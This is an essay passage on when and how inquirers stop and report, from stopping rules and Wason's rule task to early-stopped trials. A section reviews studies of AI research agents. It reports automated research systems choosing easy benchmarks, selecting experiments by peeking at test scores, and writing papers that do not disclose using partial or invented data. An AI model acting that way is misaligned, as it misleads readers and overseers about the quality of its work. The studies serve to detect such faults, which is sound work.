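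In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave conditions that guarantee an investigator can't reason to a foregone conclusion in this way. They also showed how the result depends on an assumption called countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Statisticians sometimes violate this assumption by using an "improper" prior, which spreads credence evenly over an infinite range. Suppose Ruth uses such a prior for the difference in growth between two feeds, and the feeds are in fact identical. If she keeps collecting data for long enough, she is certain at some point to become 95% confident that the new feed is better.

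Even a proper prior doesn't protect Ruth from being misled when the truth is a possibility she has ruled out. If she spreads her credence smoothly over all the differences and gives none to the feeds being exactly equal, she can still reach the same false conclusion when they are equal. Her guarantee against being misled holds only on average over the possibilities she takes seriously, which don't include this one. Someone who suspects the feeds are equal therefore has reason to ask how she decided when to stop, although Ruth may think it doesn't matter.

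The stopping rule also matters to a Bayesian who doesn't see all the data. Suppose a researcher reports only that his result was significant at the 5% level. If he checked the data once and had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the report is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. If he checked up to ten times, the chance of a false positive rises to 19.4%, so the report is at most about 5 times as likely, even if he was certain to detect a real effect. Starting from even odds, a reader should have a credence of about 0.94 in the first case and no more than 0.84 in the second. Bayesians are right that the stopping rule adds no evidence about which hypothesis is true when readers have the complete sequence of results and a shared prior. But readers of research reports seldom have the complete sequence, and it is reasonable in any case to ask how often a procedure leads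 to false conclusions.

### The cost of deciding when to stop

All these results ignore the time and effort that the calculations take. Weitzman remarks that comparing every possible sequence would be unwieldy unless there were very few boxes, and much of his rule's appeal is that it avoids this. When no such shortcut exists, Ruth also has to decide how long to spend working out what to do.

She gains about 0.04 by planning to stop at a lead of three instead of testing twice, and a third time if the results disagree. If the time needed to work out the better plan is worth more to her than that, she shouldn't work it out. But she would have to do the calculation to learn that the gain is 0.04. She could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but the estimate would take time too, so she would have to decide whether to make it, and so on without end.

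In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes this regress as a ladder of decision problems. At the bottom, a person chooses an action. One level up, she can choose a method for deciding on the action, above that a method for choosing that method, and so on. Some theorists try to find a limit to the ladder, or a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same action, and call whatever follows from it rational. Thorstad objects that such models are far from the situation of people with limited minds. He also objects that if a rational higher-level choice makes everything below it rational, we can't say that someone decided sensibly how to think but then thought badly.

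Another response, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is that at some level people should stop deliberating and settle for an action that is good enough. Thorstad agrees that people should often act without deliberating further, but thinks this is what needs explaining. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a good enough result, and deciding what counts as good enough can itself take deliberation.

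Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if it has the highest expected value of those available, and a method of deciding is rational if using it has the highest expected value of the available methods. The time and effort spent thinking count in judging the method but not the action. Each level has its own problem, so no one has to solve them all at once, and people probably face only the first few. They also don't have to describe these problems to themselves. Thorstad cites research suggesting that people often regulate their thinking by feelings that arise as they deliberate, such as a sense that an answer may be wrong.

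Suppose Ruth plans to test twice, and again if the results disagree, because this plan is easy and usually works well. Her first two tests agree, so she stops, but on the numbers above another test would have been worth doing. On Thorstad's view, she may have been rational to rely on a simple plan even though stopping was irrational. This avoids the economist Frank Knight's 1921 conclusion that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when thinking is not worth the effort.

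This works better as a way of judging Ruth than as advice to her. It doesn't tell her which method of deciding has the highest expected value, and trying to find out would take more time. Thorstad can reply that a standard for judging decisions needn't also be a method for making them, just as Ruth's tests can be accurate without her first testing them forever. A harder question is whether it is fair to call her stopping irrational if discovering that she should go on would have taken too much time. Thorstad accepts such verdicts, and says that a mother who borrows too much because more urgent worries take up her attention acted irrationally, although she deliberated rationally. Someone who finds that harsh can still judge the decision separately from the deliberation behind it, and call Ruth's decision to stop a mistake instead of a failure of rationality.

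## Studies of human inquirers

Weitzman's Pandora knows what each box costs to open and how likely its prizes are. Real inquirers often have to start without such figures, and sometimes without a list of possible answers. Psychologists have given people small problems of this kind and recorded how they search. Some of the best evidence about stopping comes from medicine, where researchers have run many trials on the same questions and stopped some early.

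### Guessing a rule from examples

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told each of 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule, which they had to discover, was that the numbers must be in increasing order. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. They kept a written record so that they didn't have to rely on memory. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

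One first-year student, aged 19, went about it like this:

| Numbers | Her reason, in brief | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes | |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Yes | |
| 20, 22, 24 | Even numbers in order | Yes | |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added each time | Yes | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 2, 6, 10 | Middle number is the average of the others | Yes | |
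| 1, 50, 99 | Middle number is the average of the others | Yes | Middle number is the average of the others (wrong) |
| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Yes | |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Yes | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12, 8, 4 | Same number subtracted each time | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

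The four sets she tried before her first announcement all rose in steps of two, so they fitted both her rule and Wason's. A set such as 1, 4, 9 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks her rule but fits his. She needed 17 minutes and five announcements to find his rule.

A third-year student got the rule right the first time, in nine minutes. She tried even numbers rising by two, then changed the step to four, reversed the order, dropped the fixed step, and finally dropped the even numbers. Only the reversed set broke the rule, so she could tell that the order was all that mattered.

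She was one of six students whose first announcement was right. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six who were right the first time tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing, while the 22 who were wrong tried 3.7. Fifteen of those 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with a reason they had given.

Some students found it hard to give up a rule even after Wason had rejected it. In more than half the cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rejected rule. A few students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new. Wason compares this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how someone pronounced it.

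Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to. He had asked the students to use as few sets as possible, and he told them whether an announced rule was right without stating any penalty for a wrong one, so announcing early could have been an efficient way to test a rule. But the students were considerably surprised to learn that they were wrong, which suggests that many of them had been confident. The successful students also tried both more sets and more varied ones, and the experiment can't show which helped them.

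### When it makes sense to test favourable cases

Wason's results became a standard example of confirmation bias, the supposed tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that his students were using a more sensible strategy that happens to fail on his problem. They call it a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis mainly on cases where one expects to find the property of interest and seldom on cases where one doesn't.

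A positive test can refute a hypothesis. Suppose a student thinks the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 1, 3, 5. If the true rule is "three even numbers", the answer is no, and she learns she is wrong. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", *only* positive tests can show her she is wrong, because any set that breaks her rule also breaks the true one. Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that it covered the obvious guesses, so no positive test of those guesses could fail.

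"Trying to prove yourself wrong" can therefore mean testing cases that your hypothesis says will lack the property, or testing the cases most likely to refute it. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second. Klayman and Ha show that for rare properties, the two strategies often conflict.

Suppose trout are dying in 100 of a county's 1,000 tanks, and Ruth's hypothesis is that they die in exactly those tanks fed by a new pipe. Trout are dying in 60 of the 100 tanks fed by a new pipe, so her hypothesis is wrong about the other 40. It is also wrong about the 40 tanks elsewhere in which trout are dying. She has a 40% chance of finding a counterexample if she inspects a tank fed by a new pipe, and about a 4.4% chance if she inspects one of the other 900.

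To see why, let p(t) be the proportion of cases that have the property and p(h) the proportion that the hypothesis predicts will have it. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. The cases with the property consist of those the hypothesis correctly predicts and those it misses:

p(t) = (1 − z⁺) × p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h)).

If the hypothesis is about the right size, p(h) and p(t) both roughly equal p, and the equation simplifies to z⁺/z⁻ = (1 − p)/p. In the county, p is 0.1, so a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. A positive test is better whenever fewer than half of cases have the property, and Klayman and Ha think this is true of most properties people investigate. Schizophrenia, for instance, affects less than 1% of people.

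Wason's rule meets this condition. As Klayman and Ha point out, only about one in six sets of three numbers drawn from a large range is in increasing order. But the hypothesis "increasing by two" covers far fewer sets, so it is much too narrow and the comparison no longer holds. A student can't know this beforehand, but she could ask whether her rule is suspiciously narrow.

Which test is better also depends on which mistakes matter. A personnel director who is mainly worried about hiring incompetent people should check on the applicants he judged competent. A doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease should worry more about the patients she has declared healthy, and she needs negative tests to find the cases she missed.

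A 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, described by Klayman and Ha, gives the best reason to doubt that Wason's students simply needed to run more negative tests. Participants worked on the same problem, but instead of hearing that a set did or didn't fit, they heard that it was a "DAX" or a "MED". Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each. Looking for examples of MED led them to try sets they would otherwise have ignored.

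People may choose positive tests out of a habit that usually works, and may keep to it where it doesn't. Klayman and Ha don't claim that people have worked out that the conditions are right for such tests. Other researchers have continued to look for more charitable interpretations of what participants do. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, for example, compares rule discovery with the evaluation of a given hypothesis, and offers alternatives to the confirmation-bias account. A run of tests on tanks near the pipe therefore doesn't by itself show that Daniel is biased. The owner should ask how likely each test was to come out against copper if copper was not the cause.

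### Where hypotheses come from

Wason's students could think of the right rule fairly easily once they gave up the wrong ones. In other inquiries, the right answer doesn't occur to anyone at first, and testing the existing candidates won't produce it. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, studied how people come up with new hypotheses in such cases. They taught participants to use a programmable robot called BigTrak, then asked them to discover how an unfamiliar key, marked for repetition, worked. Participants could run whatever experiments they liked by writing a short program, predicting what the robot would do, and running the program.

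The 20 adults in the first study found new hypotheses in two main ways. Some, called theorists in later work, searched their memories for ideas about what such a key might do and proposed the correct rule before they had enough evidence to infer it. Others, called experimenters, ran experiments without any hypothesis in mind and generalized from the results.

In the second study, participants had to think of hypotheses before they could run any experiments. Those who failed to think of the correct rule at that stage discovered it later only by generalizing from experimental results. Klahr and Dunbar therefore describe discovery as a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. People use a hypothesis to choose which experiment to run, and a surprising result to decide where to look for the next hypothesis. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*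 (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more searches, one over ways of representing the data and one over kinds of experiment.

This matters for judging inquiries because an experiment without a hypothesis can look aimless. Ruth gave a credence of 0.10 to "something else". Tests of copper, parasites and oxygen could raise that figure without telling her what the something else was. If she then spent a day moving fish between tanks and noting what happened, she would be searching for a hypothesis that she couldn't find in her memory, though the owner might complain that she wasn't testing anything. The two studies don't establish how long she should keep exploring, or whether people who explore this way do better outside the laboratory.

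### Clinical trials that stop early

A clinical trial often has a planned size, but its investigators may look at the results early and stop if the treatment seems to be working. Repeated looks can produce false alarms, as the previous section explained. Investigators who stop at a favourable moment may also overestimate how well a treatment works, even when it does work.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to be working with 424 that didn't. The trials covered 63 medical questions. For each trial they calculated a relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Reviewers who couldn't see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

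On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the matching trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matching trials combined showed no statistically significant benefit.

The gap was largest in stopped trials with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for 200 to 500, and 0.88 for more than 500. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account. This makes sense because such rules mainly limit how often a trial finds a benefit when there is none, and don't ensure that the estimated benefit is the right size.

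The comparison is observational, because nobody assigned trials at random to stop early. Several statisticians objected, in letters published under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), that this makes the gap nearly meaningless. Berry, Carlin and Connor compared the method to running a drug trial and then counting the patients who did well as treated and those who did badly as controls. The treated group would look better even if the drug did nothing.

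An example shows how much of this objection is right. Suppose a medicated feed saves 10 trout in every 100, but each half of a trial is so noisy that it shows either 20 saved per 100 or none, with equal probability. The investigators stop after the first half if it shows 20.

| | Share of trials | Average estimate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the first half | 50% | 20 | Half |
| Ran to completion | 50% | 5 | Full |
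| All trials, weighted by size | 100% | 10 | |

The stopped trials exaggerate the benefit by a factor of two. But comparing them with the completed trials suggests a factor of four, because the completed trials are the ones that started badly, and they understate the benefit. Averaging all the trials, weighted by size, gives the right answer, as Goodman, Berry and Wittes pointed out in their letter. They also warned that leaving stopped trials out of the average would introduce a bias.

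In a reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori accepted that their comparison could somewhat inflate the gap, to the extent that the completed trials had stopping rules they never used. Only 55 of the 424 trials reported a rule planned in advance, but Guyatt and his colleagues concede that published methods rarely show which trials had no provision for stopping. They also cite a second comparison, which included the stopped trials in the pooled result for each question and gave a ratio of 0.85. At that ratio, a treatment that really cuts the risk by 20% would appear to cut it by 32% in a trial that stopped early.

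Several of the same researchers have since treated the problem mathematically. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, find that allowing early stopping usually biases the average estimate by less than 10% of the true benefit. The exaggeration is mostly in the trials that stop early, especially if stopping was unlikely. They also show how to get an almost unbiased estimate by combining trials. So the two sides are now closer than the letters suggest. Allowing early stopping can be nearly unbiased over many trials, but a reader of a single stopped trial should still expect its estimate to be too high.

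Even so, stopping may be the right decision. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney describe a trial that added radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus and stopped enrolling after 90 patients. Three years later, 30% of the patients who had received radiotherapy were alive, and none of the others were. Withholding radiotherapy from more patients to get a more precise figure would be hard to defend. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming think investigators should use existing statistical methods to correct the estimate, and should not be discouraged from stopping. An inquirer can therefore stop at a sensible time and still be at fault for reporting the uncorrected result. Bassler and colleagues nevertheless want rules that require many events before anyone considers stopping, because investigators seldom make the correction.

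### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who criticizes an investigator for stopping too soon has to judge her decision by what she knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies of how well people do this. Undergraduates read about medical and gambling decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, and about how those decisions turned out. Depending on the study, the students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision-maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

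People can often reasonably infer something about a decision from its outcome. If a surgeon's patient dies, perhaps the surgeon missed a warning sign that the reader hasn't heard about. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this inference by making sure participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Participants therefore had no good reason to rate the thinking differently depending on the outcome.

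The replication by Aiyer and colleagues also changed the design of the original experiment. Baron and Hershey's participants had judged several versions of the heart operation, so they could compare good and bad outcomes directly. In the replication, each participant judged a decision with only one outcome. The effect appeared in both experiments, so it occurs whether or not people can compare outcomes.

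Baron and Hershey suggested that outcome bias works partly through hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. On that account, someone who learns that an operation failed comes to think the surgeon should have seen it coming. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested this idea against the view that the two biases affect judgments separately, and reported independent effects. If they are right, reminding the hatchery owner how uncertain the case looked on the first morning would not be enough to make him judge Daniel fairly. He might need to assess Daniel's conduct before he learns what was killing the fish.

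### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

Some scientific journals have adopted a version of that remedy. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and planned methods, and reviewers assess them before anyone knows the results. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the researchers find. The reviewers can't favour a study for its positive results, and the researchers have less reason to search for an analysis that produces them. *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) notes that the format also separates planned from unplanned research.

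Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is suspicious even without the comparison to registered reports. If every hypothesis in those papers had been true, and every study had a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, only about 90% of the results would have been positive. Some of the hypotheses were presumably false, so the expected figure is lower. Either researchers weren't publishing many of their negative results, or they were getting positive results in ways that a fixed plan would have prevented. Scheel and colleagues think a reduction in one or both of these practices plausibly explains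 the lower figure in registered reports.

The gap of 52 percentage points in positive results may overstate the effect of the format, because researchers choose which format to use. Someone who wants to repeat a finding she distrusts may prefer a registered report, since she can be sure of publishing a negative result. Registered reports might therefore test more false hypotheses to begin with. A low rate of positive results also doesn't show by itself that the research is good, since badly designed studies can fail to detect real effects.

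Registration suits some inquiries better than others. Ruth could have registered her trial with two clean tanks. She could also have registered a plan to keep testing until one explanation was three results ahead, because that rule settles in advance what she will do after each result. Klahr and Dunbar's experimenters got their hypothesis from the data, so they could not have registered it before they began, but they could have registered a separate test of it afterwards.

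### Answering for the process or for the result

Registered reports change when reviewers judge an inquiry. An employer can also change what people expect to be judged on. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested the effects of such a change in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. They randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the quality of their reasoning, for both, or for neither. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups are better evidence of cause than the comparisons between clinical trials or between journal articles.

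Forecasters who were held accountable forecast more accurately than those who weren't. Those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast accurately. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

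This result is a problem for the view that it is always better to judge the process. One reason may be that a tournament, unlike most research, has many questions with clear answers that arrive within months. A forecaster who is judged on her accuracy can try different methods and keep those that work, including methods that no guidelines recommend. The owner of a hundred hatcheries could judge Daniel on his accuracy too, if the owner eventually found out what had killed the fish in each. An owner with one hatchery and no definite answer would have to rely on his own idea of a good investigation and on Daniel's account of how he investigated.

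## Controlled experiments on AI research agents

Researchers can return an AI agent to an earlier point in its inquiry, change one fact, and see whether it still makes the same choice. This lets them find out what the agent responds to without relying on its own account of why it stopped or why it preferred one result to another. The hatchery owner can't rerun Daniel's first morning this way to see whether he still goes home early.

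### Stopping when a source has failed

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop using a search tool that no longer works. Each question required facts from two of the ten paragraphs in a collection, and the agent had eight actions to search, look up a keyword or answer. In one condition, the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others, the tool worked throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. Across these conditions, an agent would do badly if it either always gave up early or never gave up.

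After each result, the researchers asked the agent for a one-word verdict, useful or useless, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect what it did next. Where they recorded these judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and otherwise they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

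These figures show that the agents seldom stopped, but not why they stopped when they did. An agent may answer more often after five useless results than after one simply because it has taken more steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has just received its fourth result. In one history, it judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the first useful and the next three useless. If it uses the run of useless results to decide whether the source has failed, it should be more likely to answer in the first history, where the run is longer. The contrast is the probability of answering after an unbroken run minus the probability after an interrupted one, pooled over decisions made after three to six results. An agent that responds only to the number of steps gets a contrast of zero, because both histories are equally long.

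A negative contrast is harder to interpret, because an agent that found something useful earlier may have enough information to be right to answer. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current run. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

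They then changed the instructions in several ways. The table gives the contrast and the average success rate for two of the models.

| Change | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.448 | −0.07 | 0.509 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 0.423 | +0.01 | 0.517 |
| Stated budget of eight actions | −0.20 | 0.464 | 0.00 | 0.581 |
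| Stated budget and a price per search | −0.19 | 0.458 | +0.09 | 0.575 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.18 | 0.439 | +0.08 | 0.526 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 0.426 | not run | not run |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | 0.474 | +0.33 | 0.572 |

Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but it did so regardless of the evidence. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Permission hardly affected the other two small models. Telling the models their budget made all three small models answer, but mostly on the last action.

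Given Good's theorem, waiting until the last action to answer is not obviously a mistake when searches carry no penalty. But the small models also waited when each search carried a penalty of one twentieth of the reward for a right answer, and the theorem does not justify waiting in that case.

The stopping rule was to answer after five consecutive useless results. When the researchers only stated the rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, and the other two open models didn't follow it. When the researchers enforced it, the scaffold forced the agent to answer, which guaranteed that the contrast would become positive. Success also rose by 0.026 to 0.097 for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more informative. The agents' own judgments may not have been essential to this gain, because a crude check for words shared with the question did about as well.

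Success rates alone would not have distinguished these ways of stopping. Qwen3-32B was right slightly more often with a stated budget than with the enforced rule, though its stopping depended on the evidence only under the enforced rule. The researchers doubled the budget, which showed whether agents were waiting for a deadline or responding to evidence. The small models that had been told their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to a failing source and were right no more often. Agents under the enforced rule answered at the same point as before.

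Most of this evidence comes from small models. Three of the four models tested in most of the conditions have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, was the only unaided agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, but it also answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures.

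The researchers defined the contrast after seeing some of their results, which is normally a reason for caution. But they then registered predictions about it and tested them on 300 new questions, and all nineteen tests came out as predicted.

### Choosing which result to report

An agent that runs several experiments also has to decide which one to write up. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task through to a finished paper. They invented a task so that neither system could recall the answers from training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. For example, the rule might be to accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to develop a method that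 learns to classify the rows.

The researchers suspected four faults and tested for each in a separate experiment. To see whether the systems chose easy benchmarks, the researchers offered them twenty datasets of graded difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and invented a previous best score for each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the previous scores, and 18% when it couldn't.

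To catch a system training on test data, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Three of The AI Scientist v2's twenty runs scored 100%. But neither system had looked at the test labels. In the suspicious runs, the systems had used only part of the data or had made up a new dataset, and their papers didn't always disclose this. This would mislead a reader just as training on test data would, but it requires a different remedy.

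The researchers also looked for misuse of metrics. They supplied two equally good measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. They found no sign that either system preferred the measure with the higher score, but the order of the measures in the instructions did matter. Agent Laboratory used only the measure that gives more weight to varied shapes in all twenty runs where it was listed first, but usually used both when the measure for varied colours was first. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported something other than these two measures.

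The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose between methods using a validation set and keep the test set for one final check. Both systems have a step that scores completed experiments and picks the most promising, and this step could see the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of twenty projects, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. If the selection step had ignored test scores, its choices would have stayed the same.

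| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original scores | Agent Laboratory: reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2: original scores | The AI Scientist v2: reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift could be sensible. A careful researcher who saw an excellent validation score next to a terrible test score would suspect a bug, and might not build on that experiment. But that suspicion gives her no reason to pick the experiment with the worst validation score, as The AI Scientist v2 did about half the time.

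The experiment shows what the selection responds to, but not how much it inflates the published results, which depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods guess at random between accept and reject. The best of the five will score about 56% on average on a test set of 100 items, but only about 50.6% on one of 10,000, the size used in this experiment. Post-hoc selection therefore inflates results most when the test set is small or there are many candidates.

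Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They inserted some of the faults by hand because leakage and metric misuse seldom or never occurred naturally. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of the run. With this added material, the share of projects with post-hoc selection that it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

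This is good evidence that a project's records can reveal faults that aren't apparent from its paper. It doesn't show that the auditor is ready for use, because even with logs and code it flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would have that fault. The comparison also adds the logs and the code at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

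### Testing whether models revise without drift

These experiments with search tools and test scores concern decisions. Other researchers have used the martingale property to measure how models change their credences. Under this property, a rational thinker can't predict the direction of her next revision.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression. They gave models questions about future events, contested moral and political opinions, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated how confident the model was at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line:

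change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant.

The slope M is zero if the earlier credence doesn't predict the change. A positive M means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1 and a model starts with credences of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the gap between them will grow by 0.05 on average.

When models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These are effects per step of reasoning, so they can accumulate. An instruction to think critically reduced the average over all set-ups only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

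As with Daniel's hundred cases, the drift could instead come from initial credences that were too close to 0.5. If thinking corrected them, M would be positive even though the model was becoming more accurate. He et al. have some evidence against this explanation. Among the forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero also tended to be less accurate. They take this to show that entrenchment harms accuracy, but it is a correlation across set-ups, and a weaker model might both entrench more and forecast worse. They found no such correlation for paper decisions.

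The models in that study mostly reasoned about information they already had. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as new data arrived. Over ten rounds, the models chose batches of experiments to find good proteins, catalysts or reaction conditions, and the researchers looked up the results in existing datasets.

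They first had to correct a problem with the test itself. Nobody can read a model's credences exactly. Suppose the judge happens to overestimate a model's credence at one stage. Its next estimate will probably be lower, so the model will seem to have retreated from a belief it never held that strongly. If true credences have a variance of 0.04 and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.01, a perfectly rational model would get a slope of

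−0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2.

Errors in the readings can make a rational agent appear to overreact to evidence. Akke and colleagues removed this bias by using the reading from one stage earlier, whose error is independent of the errors in the two readings being compared. In a simulation of a rational agent, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The bias pushes the slope downwards, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

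After the correction, the slopes were still negative. The models overreacted to new data whether or not their instructions included the chemical names and properties, and their credences moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. A second check, which compares the sum of squared changes in credence with the reduction in uncertainty, also found too much movement. Again, a model that began overconfident and then corrected itself using the data would produce similar results.

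So language models can be either stubborn or fickle. In the study by He and colleagues, models became more entrenched in their views as they reasoned, while in the study by Akke and colleagues, models gave too much weight to a few noisy results. The models and subjects also differed between the studies, so the presence of new data may not fully explain the contrast.

A model's probabilities can drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Falck and colleagues had reported violations of the martingale property in 2024, but on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Kim and colleagues found that the violation in ordinary question answering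 was largely temporary, though a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the property to hold.

Conditionalization also implies that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the final credence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that order does affect language models, while a standard statistical model reached the same final state in every order. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games at first updated in a roughly Bayesian way but got worse as the interaction went on. Larger models don't always update better. *BayesBench* (2026) describes some that moved to extreme predictions about a coin when the evidence supported a moderate one, and warns that accuracy at the end can hide such errors.

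A model can also satisfy the martingale property and still investigate badly, as Akke and colleagues acknowledge. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the model with a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments. The difference between their final credences in the true hypothesis measures how much the model loses through its updating and its choice of experiments combined.

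### Intending to explore

Akke and colleagues also found that models using a reasoning mode mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces but mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tried. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual its choices were or how far they were from earlier ones.

The researchers think the models did intend to explore, but the results already in their context kept them from doing so. To test this, they removed the list of past results from the instructions of models that also had a statistical tool, which could still learn from those results and recommend candidates. The models then chose much more uncertain candidates, and their choices matched their stated intentions better. But adding an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures of exploration.

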